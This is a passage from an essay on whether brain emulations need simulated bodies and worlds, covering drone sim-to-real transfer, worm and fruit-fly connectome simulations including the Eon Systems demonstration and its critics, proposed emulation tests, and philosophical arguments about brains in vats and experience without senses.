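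The rest of the drone did need real data. Its camera sat on a flexible mount, and its angle shifted after every crash or repair. To correct for this, the team flew the course with one of their safer controllers and adjusted the camera angles by comparing where the gates appeared in the images with where they should have appeared. Hard turns also pushed the accelerometer past its 16g limit, which made its readings wildly wrong, so the team had the drone switch to the accelerations predicted by a model of its flight. The controller that won the time trial had crashed in two of its four flights before this change and completed all three afterwards, although seven flights are too few to measure reliability.

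The simulator predicted lap times well but crashes poorly, because it didn't accurately reproduce the errors in the drone's visual estimate of its position. The modelling of the air was good enough, and the worst gap was in the signals that reached the controller. Some faults would have been hard to foresee. Long camera cables bent under acceleration and touched other parts, and the resulting interference spoiled between 8% and 75% of the images in ten recorded flights. The drone also could not detect other drones, so when Bahnam and colleagues entered it in a four-drone race, it flew into one of them. *On Your Own* (2025), which compares human and robot racing results, still lists better transfer from simulation to reality among the open research questions.

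### Real nervous systems in simulated surroundings

Neuroscientists have run the reverse test, putting a real animal in a simulated world. In *Multisensory Control of Hippocampal Spatiotemporal Selectivity*, Ravassard and colleagues (2013) recorded from rats' place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when the animal is in a particular spot. The rats ran along a virtual track while an apparatus held their bodies in place. Far fewer place cells were active on the virtual track than on a real one. The rats could see the scenery and feel their legs moving, but they lacked the usual inner-ear signals and any useful smells or textures.

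Aronov and Tank (2014) built a virtual world in which rats could turn their bodies and walk in any direction, and found patterns of brain activity similar to those in the real world. The comparison isn't clean, because the two laboratories used different equipment and tasks. But it suggests that the missing activity depended on some of the signals that come from turning, and that better graphics would not have restored it. Watching an animal's behaviour may also not be enough to validate its simulated surroundings, because a rat can run to the end of a track for its reward in both the real and virtual worlds while its hippocampus is doing something different in each.

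Much cruder surroundings can be enough for a much simpler purpose. Kagan and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*, grew human and mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a version of the video game Pong. Some electrodes signalled where the ball was, and activity at others moved the paddle. The culture received predictable stimulation when it hit the ball and unpredictable stimulation when it missed. Its rallies became longer over a session, and the improvement depended on feedback about the results of its activity. Longer rallies can't establish sentience, and other neuroscientists objected strongly to the word. The experiment does suggest that a feedback loop through a few electrodes can be enough to change what neurons do, but it doesn't show what the same neurons would have done in a brain.

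### A body and a world for a simulated brain

No one has had to build surroundings for a simulated human brain, but in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what they would require. An "adequate" body and environment, in their terms, give the simulated brain enough of the right information to function, so that researchers can evaluate it. A "convincing" body feels nearly or wholly like the original, and a convincing environment is hard or impossible for the simulated person to tell from reality. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that video-game software was probably already adequate for testing, and that a convincing environment might be necessary only for the simulated person's long-term well-being.

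The estimate for the body started from an existing simulation of 30 muscles in the upper limb, which took 240 seconds to compute each frame. Scaling it up to the body's 600 or so muscles gave about a hundred trillion arithmetic operations per second. A coarser model with 200 rigid bones already ran on an ordinary workstation.

A convincing environment for all the senses would take an estimated several hundred trillion operations per second. Vision takes the largest share. One estimate for realistic lighting at 30 images a second was between about 520 and 1,040 trillion, though computing fine detail only where the eye is pointing was expected to reduce this a good deal. Sound in a space two metres in each direction might take up to 16 trillion. For touch, the program has to calculate the forces and vibrations on the skin, perhaps a thousand or more times a second to feel realistic. A fairly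 simple model would probably do for smell, because the human nose picks up little detail in space or time. Taste is also simple except during eating, when the texture of the food in the mouth may need particularly fine modelling.

Sandberg and Bostrom regard all this as a minuscule fraction of the computation needed for the brain. That is true at the levels of detail they consider likely. A model of every neuron and its electrical spikes would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second, so the body and environment would add less than 0.1%. But if a much coarser model of whole populations of neurons were enough, the brain would need only about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the body and environment would need nearly as many.

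The estimate also covers scenery, sound and objects, but not other people. A friend's replies depend on what the simulated person has just said, so they can't be recorded in advance. A simulated friend might need a simulated brain of her own to stay convincing over many years. If the simulation ran at normal speed, the simulated person could talk to real friends by telephone instead, which would take much less computation.

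Merely adequate surroundings also make a simulated brain harder to test. If it behaves strangely, the model of the brain may be faulty, or the model may be correct and the person may be reacting as anyone would to a world without smells. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that a newly started emulation might need time and effort to learn to use an unfamiliar body. Researchers would have to distinguish clumsiness from inexperience from clumsiness caused by a badly copied brain.

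### Surroundings in which nobody notices anything wrong

Bostrom had already proposed a standard for simulated worlds in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003). He argued that simulating the whole universe down to its smallest particles would be impossible, but also unnecessary. The simulators need only ensure that the inhabitants, behaving in normal human ways, don't notice any irregularities. They could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and fill in the details of an object when somebody looked at it through a microscope.

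People seem to tolerate some inaccuracy in their surroundings. In an experiment that Sandberg and Bostrom cite, observers accepted changes of 20% in an object's length when they were not attending to it directly, and of 3% when they were.

But going unnoticed is a weaker standard than reproducing the original's behaviour. A simulated person who does everything the original would have done in the real surroundings won't complain that the world looks odd, because the original wouldn't have. She could still behave differently without noticing anything odd, because much of what affects our behaviour never comes to our attention. Someone who doesn't notice that a table has become 20% longer may still walk into its corner. A room that is slightly too warm can make people irritable without their thinking about the temperature. Sandberg and Bostrom report that stimulating a single neuron can influence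 an animal's decision about what it senses, so a very small change in the input may sometimes change what happens next.

If the copy only has to do something the original might well have done, small random errors in the surroundings would be no worse than the brain's own noise. Errors that always push in the same direction would be more serious. If simulated food never quite satisfied hunger, the person might gradually come to think about food all day, and might never realise that the simulation was the cause.

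The standard that inhabitants notice nothing wrong also gets easier to meet the less they know. A person who had lived in a real city would quickly notice that a simulated one had no smells, but someone who had spent her whole life in the simulation would have nothing to compare it with. This is a serious objection to using Bostrom's standard for a copy of a particular brain, but not to his own use of it, because his simulators don't have to reproduce any particular person or history.

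Aviation regulators use both standards. In a routine re-evaluation of a simulator, the FAA expects its evaluators to spend about a third of their time on objective tests and the rest flying the simulator and judging how it performs. They can't rely on judgement alone, because a pilot might find the simulator entirely natural and still learn to brake too late.

### Dennett's case for a real robot

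One way to avoid modelling the surroundings is to use the real ones. In the 1990s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett was part of a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that set out to build Cog, a humanoid robot with arms and moving eyes but no legs. Dennett (1994), in *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot*, admits that building a robot looks extravagant, since economists don't build tiny robotic stock exchanges to test their theories and civil engineers have largely replaced scale models of bridges with computer models.

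He denies that a real body and world supply some "special vital juice" that virtual ones lack. His reason for using them is practical. He has a hunch that designers who don't have to make a machine look after itself in the real world will tend to overlook or misunderstand the hardest problems. Cog's team had to ask how much cabling an arm could carry and whether motor noise would drown out what the robot was supposed to hear. The robot's camera eyes could also jiggle out of alignment with use, so its software had to tolerate small errors in where they pointed.

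The Delft team ran into the same problem with their drone's camera three decades later, and their bent cables are the sort of thing Dennett had in mind. However, their controller learned to fly in a fairly simple simulation and then beat human champions in a real hall. Dennett's hunch therefore seems right about what designers overlook, but it doesn't follow that the learning has to take place in the real world.

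Dennett's other reason is that the real world already contains its facts. To deal intelligently with people, an agent needs access to millions or even billions of separate pieces of knowledge. Programmers can write these in by hand, or the agent can learn them from real things and real people. Cog's team hoped to save labour by letting untrained visitors spend hours teaching Cog. This advantage would be smaller for a copy of an adult brain, which would already have most of the knowledge it needed. But the builders of its virtual world would still have to put the facts into that world, and the copied person would know many of them well enough to notice a mistake.

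## What brain simulations gain from a simulated body and world

Researchers who simulate the nervous systems of worms and flies usually start from a **connectome**, a map of an animal's neurons and the synapses that connect them. Some have studied a simulated brain alone, some have built simulated bodies with no brain, and a few have joined the two. The joined versions look much more like animals, but it is hard to say why, because many simulated bodies come with software trained to move them. Such a body may behave well whatever its brain is doing.

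### How a worm finds salt

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long. The adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped all of them. The worm is good at crawling towards a salt concentration it prefers, using a method that depends on its own movement. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* explains that the worm compares how the concentration changes over successive swings of its head, rather than comparing the salt at the two ends of its body. Its neck muscles then bend the head further towards the better side.

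A short calculation shows how this can work. Suppose the worm crawls at speed v through salt whose concentration rises by G per millimetre in one direction, and that its course makes an angle α with that direction. The concentration at its head then changes at a rate of vG cos α. During a swing of 30° towards the saltier side the rate is vG cos(α − 30°), and during a swing of 30° the other way it is vG cos(α + 30°). The difference between the two is

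vG[cos(α − 30°) − cos(α + 30°)] = vG sin α

since 2 sin 30° is 1. If the worm is already heading straight for the salt, the two swings feel the same and it has no reason to turn. If it is crawling across the slope, the difference is as large as it can be. As with Beer's catching agent, a recording of one trip would be no use for another.

So a simulation of this behaviour needs a body that moves through salt, but it can be a very simple body. In *A neural network model that generates salt concentration memory-dependent chemotaxis*, the worm is a single point that moves at a constant speed. If μ is its direction of travel, then

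x' = v cos μ, y' = v sin μ, μ' = w(D − V)

where D and V are the total outputs of the motor neurons on the back and belly sides of the neck, and w is a constant. (Worms crawl lying on their sides, so bending towards the back or the belly steers them left or right.) The network that produces D and V follows the worm's anatomy. These three equations leave out the trunk, its muscles and the friction of the ground, and the model can still account for how a worm steers. It cannot account for how a worm crawls, because the programmer has supplied the speed.

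### Worms with muscles

To study crawling, researchers need a simulated body that bends. In a living worm, motor neurons sense how far the neighbouring part of the body is bending, which helps pass the wave of bending from head to tail. The body therefore helps coordinate the movement, although some motor neurons can also produce a rhythm by themselves.

*Dynamic Worm* (Kim and Shlizerman, 2018) describes a model that turns neural activity into muscle force and muscle force into movement, with feedback from the surroundings. Kim and Shlizerman injected current into chosen neurons, and only precise combinations of sensory neurons and interneurons (those between the sensory and motor neurons) made the worm crawl forward, crawl backward or turn coherently. This is decent evidence that the nervous system helped produce the movement, since a body that crawled properly by itself would have done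 so under almost any stimulation. But Kim and Shlizerman chose the stimuli after looking for ones that worked. In a simulated world, the worm's own movements would have to bring it the right stimuli at the right moments.

Waves of force applied to the outside of the simulated worm's body also produced typical worm movements. A later version of the model, described by Shlizerman and Kim (2019) in *Dynamic Worm* and based on a connectome of 279 neurons, explicitly adjusts the neurons' activity according to such forces. Lifelike activity in a simulated nervous system may therefore have started in the body.

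We can find out what feedback contributes by removing it. Biologists call this an ablation when they do it to an animal, and it should be much easier in a computer. *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* describes software that builds a simulated worm from a complete connectome and seven exchangeable modules, including one for feedback. *OpenWorm*, an overview of a long-running open-source project, lists the freedom to knock out any component as one advantage of simulating a worm. The project has joined a network model to a body in simulated fluid or gel. Its design document *DD023 Proprioceptive Feedback and Motor Coordination* specifies that when a programmer disables the simulated stretch receptors, coordination should get worse and the body's wavelength should stay within 15% of its baseline instead of within 10%. This is the right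 sort of test, but the numbers are targets for the software, not results.

BAAIWorm, which joins a brain model to a body in a three-dimensional, fluid-like space, has the strongest claim of any worm model to a working loop. Lei Ma's team published it in December 2024, according to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. The team reported that, with the loop closed, the simulated worm moved towards food along the same kind of zigzag path as a real one.

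A group tried to reproduce this in the summer of 2025 and described its mixed results in a blog post, *Frontier Approaches to Whole Brain Emulation (WBE)*. After some weeks of work on the software, the group got the simulation running. It also made a convincing animation from the original team's data for an "open-loop" run, in which nothing the worm senses affects what it does. But when the group measured the distance between the closed-loop worm and its food, the results consistently diverged from the expected behaviour. The group looked for the fault in the part of the program that calculates the food gradient and discussed its findings with one of the model's original authors. The problem may be in the published model or in the group's own setup, and one blog post is limited evidence. The attempt does illustrate how little an open-loop demonstration can reveal, since an animation of a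 wriggling worm looks the same whether or not the worm could find food.

### A fly brain without a fly, and a fly without a brain

The fruit fly has a much larger nervous system, and researchers have simulated its brain and its body separately. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium completed a connectome of the adult brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model the same year. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay for general readers, explains that the model represents all the neurons but ignores differences in their shapes and much of their chemistry.

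Each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. If V is its voltage, V₀ its resting voltage and I the input arriving from other neurons, then

τV' = −(V − V₀) + I

Each neuron's voltage rises with its input and leaks away over a time set by τ. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. The connectome supplies the connections and their strengths, which depend on the number of synapses. An estimate of which neurotransmitter each neuron uses determines whether its connections excite or inhibit. The model has no rule for learning.

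The model also has no body. To simulate the taste of sugar, an experimenter switches on the sugar-sensing neurons and watches which other neurons become active. In a passage that Futurism quotes, Shiu and colleagues say that this accurately predicted which neurons respond to tastes and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. The model also picked out pathways involved in grooming. Futurism describes this as predicting the simulated fly's motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, but a model with no muscles can only predict which neurons will fire, which is still a considerable achievement. A fixed input is enough to study what happens in the brain when sugar touches a fly, but not whether the fly would have found the sugar.

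Simulated fly bodies have the opposite limitation. NeuroMechFly is a model with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a real fly, and it runs in a program that calculates forces and contacts. Researchers trained its walking controllers to imitate real flies. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), another body model, by Vaxenburg and colleagues, has shown realistic walking and flight. Its controllers learned by trial and error and needed only high-level steering signals. A simulated fly can therefore fly realistically without a model of a fly's brain, which makes it difficult to use simulated flight as evidence about a brain model.

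### The Eon Systems demonstration

Eon Systems is a San Francisco company that hopes to emulate human brains. In March 2026, it released a video in which a simulated fly walks through a sandpit, stops to groom itself, then walks on to some banana slices and eats. Beside the fly, a brain-shaped cloud of dots lights up. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". A reporter for The Verge who had studied animal behaviour at university could not work out what the percentage measured. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, who advised the company privately, said he had told it not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

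Eon's technical account, which appeared two days after Andregg's announcement, is much more careful. It describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the simulated world switch on sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, and imaginary dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. Shiu's brain model calculates how activity spreads.
3. The program reads the activity of a few "descending" neurons, which in a real fly carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, and converts it into simple commands. Two types of neuron control steering, for example, and another controls forward speed. Feeding depends on a motor neuron for the mouthparts.
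4. NeuroMechFly's trained controllers carry out the commands, and the movement changes what the fly senses next.

Eon Systems says that 15 milliseconds may be too long for some behaviours. A fruit fly beats its wings about 200 times a second, so a flying version would complete three wingbeats before its brain received feedback from the first.

The brain's wiring, the shape of the body and the choice of descending neurons come from biological research, while the walking comes from training. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly a stimulus should drive the sensory neurons and how sharply a given amount of neural activity should turn the fly. Andregg explains that the scan covered only the brain, so the team could not trace the connections out to the muscles. The demonstration uses a handful of the more than a thousand descending neurons in a real fly. It also leaves out the nerve cord,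 where about 15,000 neurons turn the brain's signals into coordinated leg movements.

The fly also has a second brain model, a vision network that other researchers built from the connectome and trained on a visual task. Eon calls its activity "somewhat decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, says that the lights in the video come from this network. If so, the video shows activity from a different model than the one steering the fly.

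For feeding and grooming, the body added very little that was scientifically new, because Shiu's model had already simulated both without one. For escape, the bodiless model is ahead. Switching on neurons that detect an approaching object activates neurons that trigger escape, but Eon has not yet connected these to the body. Testing foraging does require a simulated body and world, because when the fly turns, its legs touch a different patch of ground and taste something else. Switching on one set of neurons in an isolated brain and waiting could not reproduce this. Whether the test is informative depends on how much of the foraging the brain model produced.

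The body that Eon added is also limited. It has joints, weight and contact with the ground, but no appetite, whereas a real fly would eventually get full and stop eating. Eon acknowledges that real flies respond differently to the same taste depending on hunger, mating and recent experience, and that its model largely lacks such states.

### What did the walking?

Eon compares its descending neurons to the controls of a car. If you know the positions of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, you can predict a good deal about where the car will go without simulating each explosion in the engine. This is a fair defence of a simplified model. But if the simulated body produces and steadies its own movement, as a car with an engine and lane-keeping does, smooth movement tells us very little about the simulated brain.

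This is essentially the critics' objection. Preserving Hope points out that a short list of rules could replace the whole connectome: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The video would look much the same. NeuroMechFly had already performed a similar task in its published videos without a connectome. Carboncopies Foundation adds that a body with its own gait and balance can smooth over errors, so that a badly timed signal from the brain still produces a step. The sandpit may make this worse, because it perhaps gave the fly only one sensible thing to do at each moment. Some news coverage missed this point. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* contrasted Eon with earlier projects that relied on machine learning instead of brain data, although the controllers that move Eon's fly also came from machine learning.

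Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed how serious the problem can be by putting a worm's brain in a fly's body. They used the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* and set the strengths of the connections as BAAIWorm had. The fly's body had 148 sensors for the positions and movements of its legs and trunk. They fed the signals from these sensors into the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random, regardless of whether a neuron normally detected touch or chemicals. They used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's 140 motor neurons into forces at 42 points on the fly's legs, rewarding it for matching the movements of real flies.

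The result walked very realistically, even though a worm has no legs and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues conclude that we learn nothing about either animal from the exercise. Because all the learning took place in the trained network, they reason that randomly connected neurons would have worked just as well as the worm's brain. The worm's neurons showed a regular rhythm while the fly walked, because the cyclical movements of the legs drove the sensory neurons. A researcher who saw only the neural recordings might easily have concluded that the worm's brain was generating the steps.

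Someone who only wants a walking machine doesn't need an accurate brain model. *Innate Orientating Behavior of a Multi-Legged Robot Driven by the Neural Circuits* describes a legged robot with a simulated worm's nervous system, and its designers wanted it to carry out particular missions. But it is a mistake to treat good walking as evidence that the brain model is accurate.

The digital sphinx does not prove that Eon's connectome did nothing, because the two systems divide the work differently. The sphinx needed a network that had learned to use a worm's brain, while Eon's controllers learned to walk separately from the brain model and only receive commands from it. But in both cases the walking is realistic because of training on real flies, so its realism can't be used to judge the brain model.

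A body model should still produce the movements that the real body produces without the brain. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar*, an article in favour of studying brains together with their bodies, describes a video of a dead trout that bends from side to side in a current and surges upstream towards a rock. Its flexible body and the swirling water are enough to produce the movement. The body of a living trout presumably does this too, so a faithful simulation should leave it to the body, and a brain model that took over the job would be a worse copy. Eon's walking controllers, unlike the trout's flexibility, stand in for thousands of neurons in the nerve cord, and they learned to walk by imitating recordings of flies, which nothing in a real fly does.

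### Taking the brain out

Two tests could show whether the brain model or the trained controller was responsible for the fly's behavior. The first would keep the body, the controllers and the hand-chosen settings but scramble the connectome, leaving the same number of neurons and synapses, with the same strengths, but connected to random partners. If the fly still found the banana and ate it, its success would not have depended on the wiring. The second would replace the brain model with Preserving Hope's three rules.

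Eon reports neither test, but the results of Shiu and colleagues allow a reasonable guess at the outcomes. In their model, activity spreads from the sugar-sensing neurons to the neurons that start feeding. In a scrambled brain, activity would probably spread everywhere or nowhere, and the fly would not eat at the right time. The three rules would probably work well. These results would be compatible, because the first would show that the connectome really was selecting the behaviour, and the second that the selection was too easy to tell us much about the rest of the brain.

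Scrambling is less straightforward if something in the system has learned to read the brain's signals. Suppose Brunton and colleagues had scrambled the worm's connections after training. The fly would almost certainly have fallen over, because the trained network would be receiving signals it had never encountered. This could be mistaken for proof that the worm's wiring mattered. A fair comparison would require training a new network for the scrambled brain, for just as long, and seeing which fly walked better. By their own reasoning, the two should walk equally well.

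Neither test shows whether the loop mattered. To find out, a researcher would have to keep the brain and replace its live inputs with recorded ones. In the sphinx, this would show how much the walking depended on current information from the legs, and holding the inputs constant would show whether the worm's neurons had any rhythm of their own. The ground matters too, because a simulated fly that had lost its feedback might, like Brown's cat, cross a flat floor easily but fail on gravel.

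Until somebody runs such tests, a simple explanation of the behaviour will usually be available. For instance, a worm switches between crawling forward and reversing at moments that look random. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* mentions an earlier model that reproduced this switching with little more than a set of probabilities for changing from one state to another. That model was not meant to describe the worm's neurons.

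### Tests for an emulation

If behaviour alone is such weak evidence, an emulation has to face other tests as well. Linssen and Koene (2025) propose two sets of tests in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*. They work for Carboncopies, so their approach is close to the one Carboncopies took in criticising Eon. They assume that emulating a human brain will one day be possible.

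Their first set of tests compares activity in the simulated network with activity in the original. No single measure is enough, so a researcher might compare how often neurons fire, how long they wait between spikes, how closely one neuron's firing follows another's, and how the network responds to a stimulus. These tests can also catch computing errors. For example, if the simulation's time steps are too large, its neurons may fire together when the real ones would not, an effect that fades as the steps get smaller.

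The second set consists of standard psychological tests of abilities such as memory, language, planning and dexterity, along with questions about the person's own past. Linssen and Koene stress that the aim is to match the original, not to score highly, so an emulation of somebody with dyslexia should have trouble reading. This standard would also improve how people judge simulated animals. An accurate copy of a clumsy fly would sometimes miss the banana, but people currently count reaching it as a success.

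There is no agreed list of tests, and Linssen and Koene regard even a thorough one as necessary but not sufficient. They also recommend comparing a simulation with altered versions of itself, and the digital sphinx suggests that this comparison is more important than they make it. In its response to Eon, Carboncopies proposes checking whether a simulated fly reproduces known rhythms and whether it has the internal compass that real flies use to track their heading. These are good checks, but the sphinx's neurons also had a rhythm. A test of neural activity therefore needs to include conditions under which a rhythm that comes from the body's movement would disappear, such as holding the legs still.

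Linssen and Koene recommend testing an emulation immediately after the upload, because they expect its personality and goals to shift afterwards. But a new emulation may still be clumsy in its unfamiliar body, as Sandberg and Bostrom expected, so a tester would probably have to start with memory and language and test dexterity later.

### From flies to people

A brain model can make correct predictions without a body, as Shiu's fly model did for feeding. A simulated worm that steers by swinging its head does need a body and a world, but the body can be a moving point. None of these studies cleanly measures what a complete simulated animal loses when only its feedback is cut.

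We can learn even less from them about human brains. Eon's fly cannot get hungry, so it can't show whether a human emulation needs the whole body. It also cannot form long-term memories. These are the most important part of a human emulation, because much of what a person does in a day depends on things learned years earlier.

Human emulations would also have the problem of trained controllers, and it could be much harder to spot. Engineers who could not work out how a scanned brain controls the muscles of speech might well connect the brain model to a language model trained on the person's letters and recorded conversations. The brain model would supply a rough intention, such as agreeing or changing the subject, and the language model would choose the words. The result might completely convince the person's friends, even if the engineers replaced the brain model with a random number generator.

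## Whether a mind needs surroundings at all

Suppose that engineers start a human brain emulation with no simulated body, no world and no recorded inputs. Its commands reach no muscles, so it can't do anything that we could observe from outside. But it might still be thinking, just as a person can think hard while lying still in the dark.

Whether a mind could exist without surroundings depends on what it needs them for. It might need them only to develop, and then manage without them. It might stop working if it ever lost them. Its thoughts might need them in order to be about one thing rather than another. Or it might be unable to have any experience without them. People can easily mistake evidence for one of these needs for evidence of another. Most of the evidence comes from living brains, so it can't settle whether a computation could have a mind at all.

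### Growing up in a body

Human minds need surroundings to develop. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, collect evidence that the body shapes the nervous system from the beginning. In the embryo, signals from non-nervous tissue cause some neighbouring tissue to become nervous tissue. Later, sensations from muscle twitches during sleep help the spinal cord match its reflexes to the body. Another study looked at ferrets, whose auditory cortex changes how it represents the position of a sound as they grow up. Researchers let infant ferrets hear sounds as they would reach an adult's ears, and the results suggested that this change comes entirely from the ears and other structures outside the nervous system.

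The neuroscientist Yadin Dudai and the philosopher Kathinka Evers applied a similar idea to simulations. Both worked on the Human Brain Project, a European Union research programme whose aims included simulating a human brain. According to Technology Networks' *Brain simulation raises questions*, they argued in the journal *Neuron* in October 2014 that a brain is always the product of its owner's experience, so a realistic simulation must be of an "experienced brain". Evers calls this "a daunting task", because much of that experience consists of the brain's interactions with the rest of the body and the person's interactions with other people. She also thinks a simulation must allow for an environment that constantly changes the brain, according to the Ethics Blog, from her research centre in Uppsala. Dudai and Evers leave open whether even such a simulation would be conscious. They think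 it could be if consciousness depends only on organisation, but not if it also requires biological matter.

If their argument is right, what a simulated brain needs depends on how engineers make it. One built from general facts about neurons would need something like a childhood. An emulation of an adult starts from a scan, and a good enough scan would capture the traces that decades of walking, eating and conversation have left in the brain. The emulation would then have the effects of a past it never lived through. But if its connections keep changing after the scan, as a living brain's do, then without surroundings they will adapt to a lack of sensory input.

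### The brain in a vat

In a well-known thought experiment, surgeons remove your brain, keep it alive in a vat of nutrients, and connect its nerves to a computer that sends the brain exactly the signals it used to receive. People tend to agree that the brain would notice no difference. Cosmelli and Thompson think people accept this too easily. They call the story an "intuition pump", Dennett's term for such stories, and follow his advice to work out the details.

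They begin with the brain's supplies. The brain needs a protective fluid that carries away waste, and something has to recycle that fluid. It also needs blood, or a substitute, and the flow has to increase wherever neurons become more active. The brain is only about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of the energy the body gets from oxygen. In a body, the brain helps to set its own glucose supply by triggering the release of cortisol and adrenaline. A fixed schedule of deliveries wouldn't work, because the brain and its supply form a closed loop, like an aircraft and the air around it, and what the brain needs at any instant depends on what it has just been doing.

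Supplying the right signals is at least as difficult. A device attached to the optic nerve would have to follow the brain's commands to the eye muscles so that it could stimulate each fibre according to where the eyes would be pointing. Muscles also have complicated dynamics. Cosmelli and Thompson cite work on feeding in the sea slug *Aplysia*, whose muscles respond slowly and in a way that depends on their recent history. The researchers concluded that the computing power of such structures outside the nervous system can rival that of the nervous system controlling them.

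A vat that did all this would regulate its own supplies, respond to the brain and interact with the outside world. Cosmelli and Thompson therefore propose, as a default hypothesis, that any adequate vat would amount to a "surrogate body" through which the brain acted in the world. This is a convincing account of what a living brain would need to have its normal life, but less convincing as a minimum, since a brain that only had to dream would not need a working substitute for eyes.

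Thompson and Cosmelli (2012), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, ask whether the body belongs to the "minimal realizing system" for consciousness. They favour the enactive approach, which treats the mind as an activity of a whole organism engaged with its surroundings, and they suggest that the whole living system gives rise to experience. The philosopher Ned Block objects that such proposals confuse what causes experience with what constitutes it. On his view, the body could be necessary for experience without being part of it, just as a stove is necessary for making hot soup but isn't an ingredient.

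Cosmelli and Thompson reply that nobody has a clear way to tell stoves from ingredients in this case. If we could switch experience on and off by altering only the neurons, we would probably conclude that the neurons were the essential part. But any change in the neurons also changes blood flow and hormones, which in turn affect the neurons, so we can't alter the neurons alone.

This shows that the experiment would be difficult, but it is weak evidence that the body is an ingredient of the mind. The heart and kidneys also regulate each other closely, and a patient whose kidneys fail will soon have heart trouble. Yet a dialysis machine can do much of the kidneys' work, and we don't conclude that the kidneys were part of his heartbeat. Cosmelli and Thompson could answer that the dialysis machine is what they mean by a surrogate. In that case their argument shows that a brain needs something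 to do the body's work, whatever it is made of.

A simulated brain needs less support than a living one. A real neuron dies without glucose, but a simulated neuron does so only if someone programs it to. An engineer can set the glucose to a healthy level with a single number, without simulating a pump to deliver it. This would not work for the chemical signals of hunger, fatigue or fright, because they vary with what the body has been doing. The engineer could also change the neurons while holding every bodily variable fixed, which Cosmelli and Thompson consider impossible in an animal. This would show which brain activity depends on the body, but not whether any experience accompanied it.

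### What the thoughts are about

In the 1970s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and lakes is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Everyone on Earth has a double there. In 1750, before anyone could analyse the liquid, a thirsty man on Earth asks for water and reaches for a glass, and his double makes the same sounds and movement. Their brains are in the same state, if we ignore the water in them, but the man on Earth is asking for H₂O and his double is asking for XYZ.

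Putnam concluded that what is in a speaker's head does not by itself determine what his words mean. Other philosophers extended the argument to thoughts. **Externalism** about content is the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. If externalism is correct, two people can make identical movements all their lives while thinking about different things. An emulation could then match its original in every test of behaviour but think about different things.

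Some philosophers reply that the two men share a thought, roughly "I want the clear, drinkable stuff around here", and that this shared thought explains why both reach for the glass. They have a point, since the men move in the same way and there is no difference in movement for the difference between H₂O and XYZ to explain. But the difference in content can still affect whether a thought is true. If somebody secretly brought the man on Earth a glass of XYZ, his thought "This is water" would be false, while the thought his double expresses in the same words about XYZ would be true.

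Philosophers disagree similarly about the brain in a vat. Cosmelli and Thompson mention three views: that nearly all its beliefs about the world are false, that its beliefs are about its artificial environment, and that it has no real beliefs. For an emulation of an adult, the answer may differ from one thought to another. Suppose the original woman had a brother. Her memories of him came from meeting him, and they reached the emulation through the scan, so an externalist has good reason to say that the emulation's memories are about him too. If the emulation then drinks simulated tea every morning for thirty years, its word "tea" may gradually come to refer to something in the computer, perhaps without the emulation noticing.

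An emulation with no surroundings might still have thoughts about real people and places because of its original's past. This assumes that a computation's symbols can be about something without an outside interpreter. Externalism about content doesn't imply that experience requires surroundings. In Putnam's story, XYZ could taste to the double exactly as water tastes to us.

### Experience without the senses

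The best evidence that experience can continue without much contact with the world comes from people who have lost that contact, temporarily or permanently. *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) reviews many such cases. In dreaming, the most familiar case, the brain blocks most incoming signals and inhibits the neurons that move the body, but the dreamer may still experience seeing a street and running down it. Ketamine, an anaesthetic, can block signals from both inside and outside the body, yet patients sometimes have vivid and terrifying experiences during surgery.

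Other patients lose only their ability to move. In locked-in syndrome, damage to the brainstem cuts nearly all the fibres that carry commands to the muscles. Most patients can still communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. A few lose these movements too, but we have strong reason to think they remain conscious, since they have lost only slightly more movement than patients who can tell us they are conscious.

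Severe Guillain-Barré syndrome comes closer to complete disconnection. Inflammation damages the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, and in the worst cases causes total paralysis and blocks much sensation. Doctors can mistake the condition for brain death, although brain scans look normal and early recordings of the brain's electrical activity are normal or only slightly slow. Before they lose the ability to communicate, many patients report vivid dreams and intense hallucinations. Afterwards most are confused and remember little, but some recall being vividly conscious while completely paralysed.

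Some of these hallucinations resemble those that people have in sensory-deprivation tanks. A tank is a much milder test, because the person inside can still feel herself breathe and wiggle her toes. In both cases the mind seems to produce its own material when the senses stop supplying it. Cosmelli and Thompson themselves cite an estimate that the brain uses no more than 1% of its energy to meet demands from the environment. They take this as a sign that most of the brain's activity regulates the body, but we would also expect it if a mind could carry on for some time without much input.

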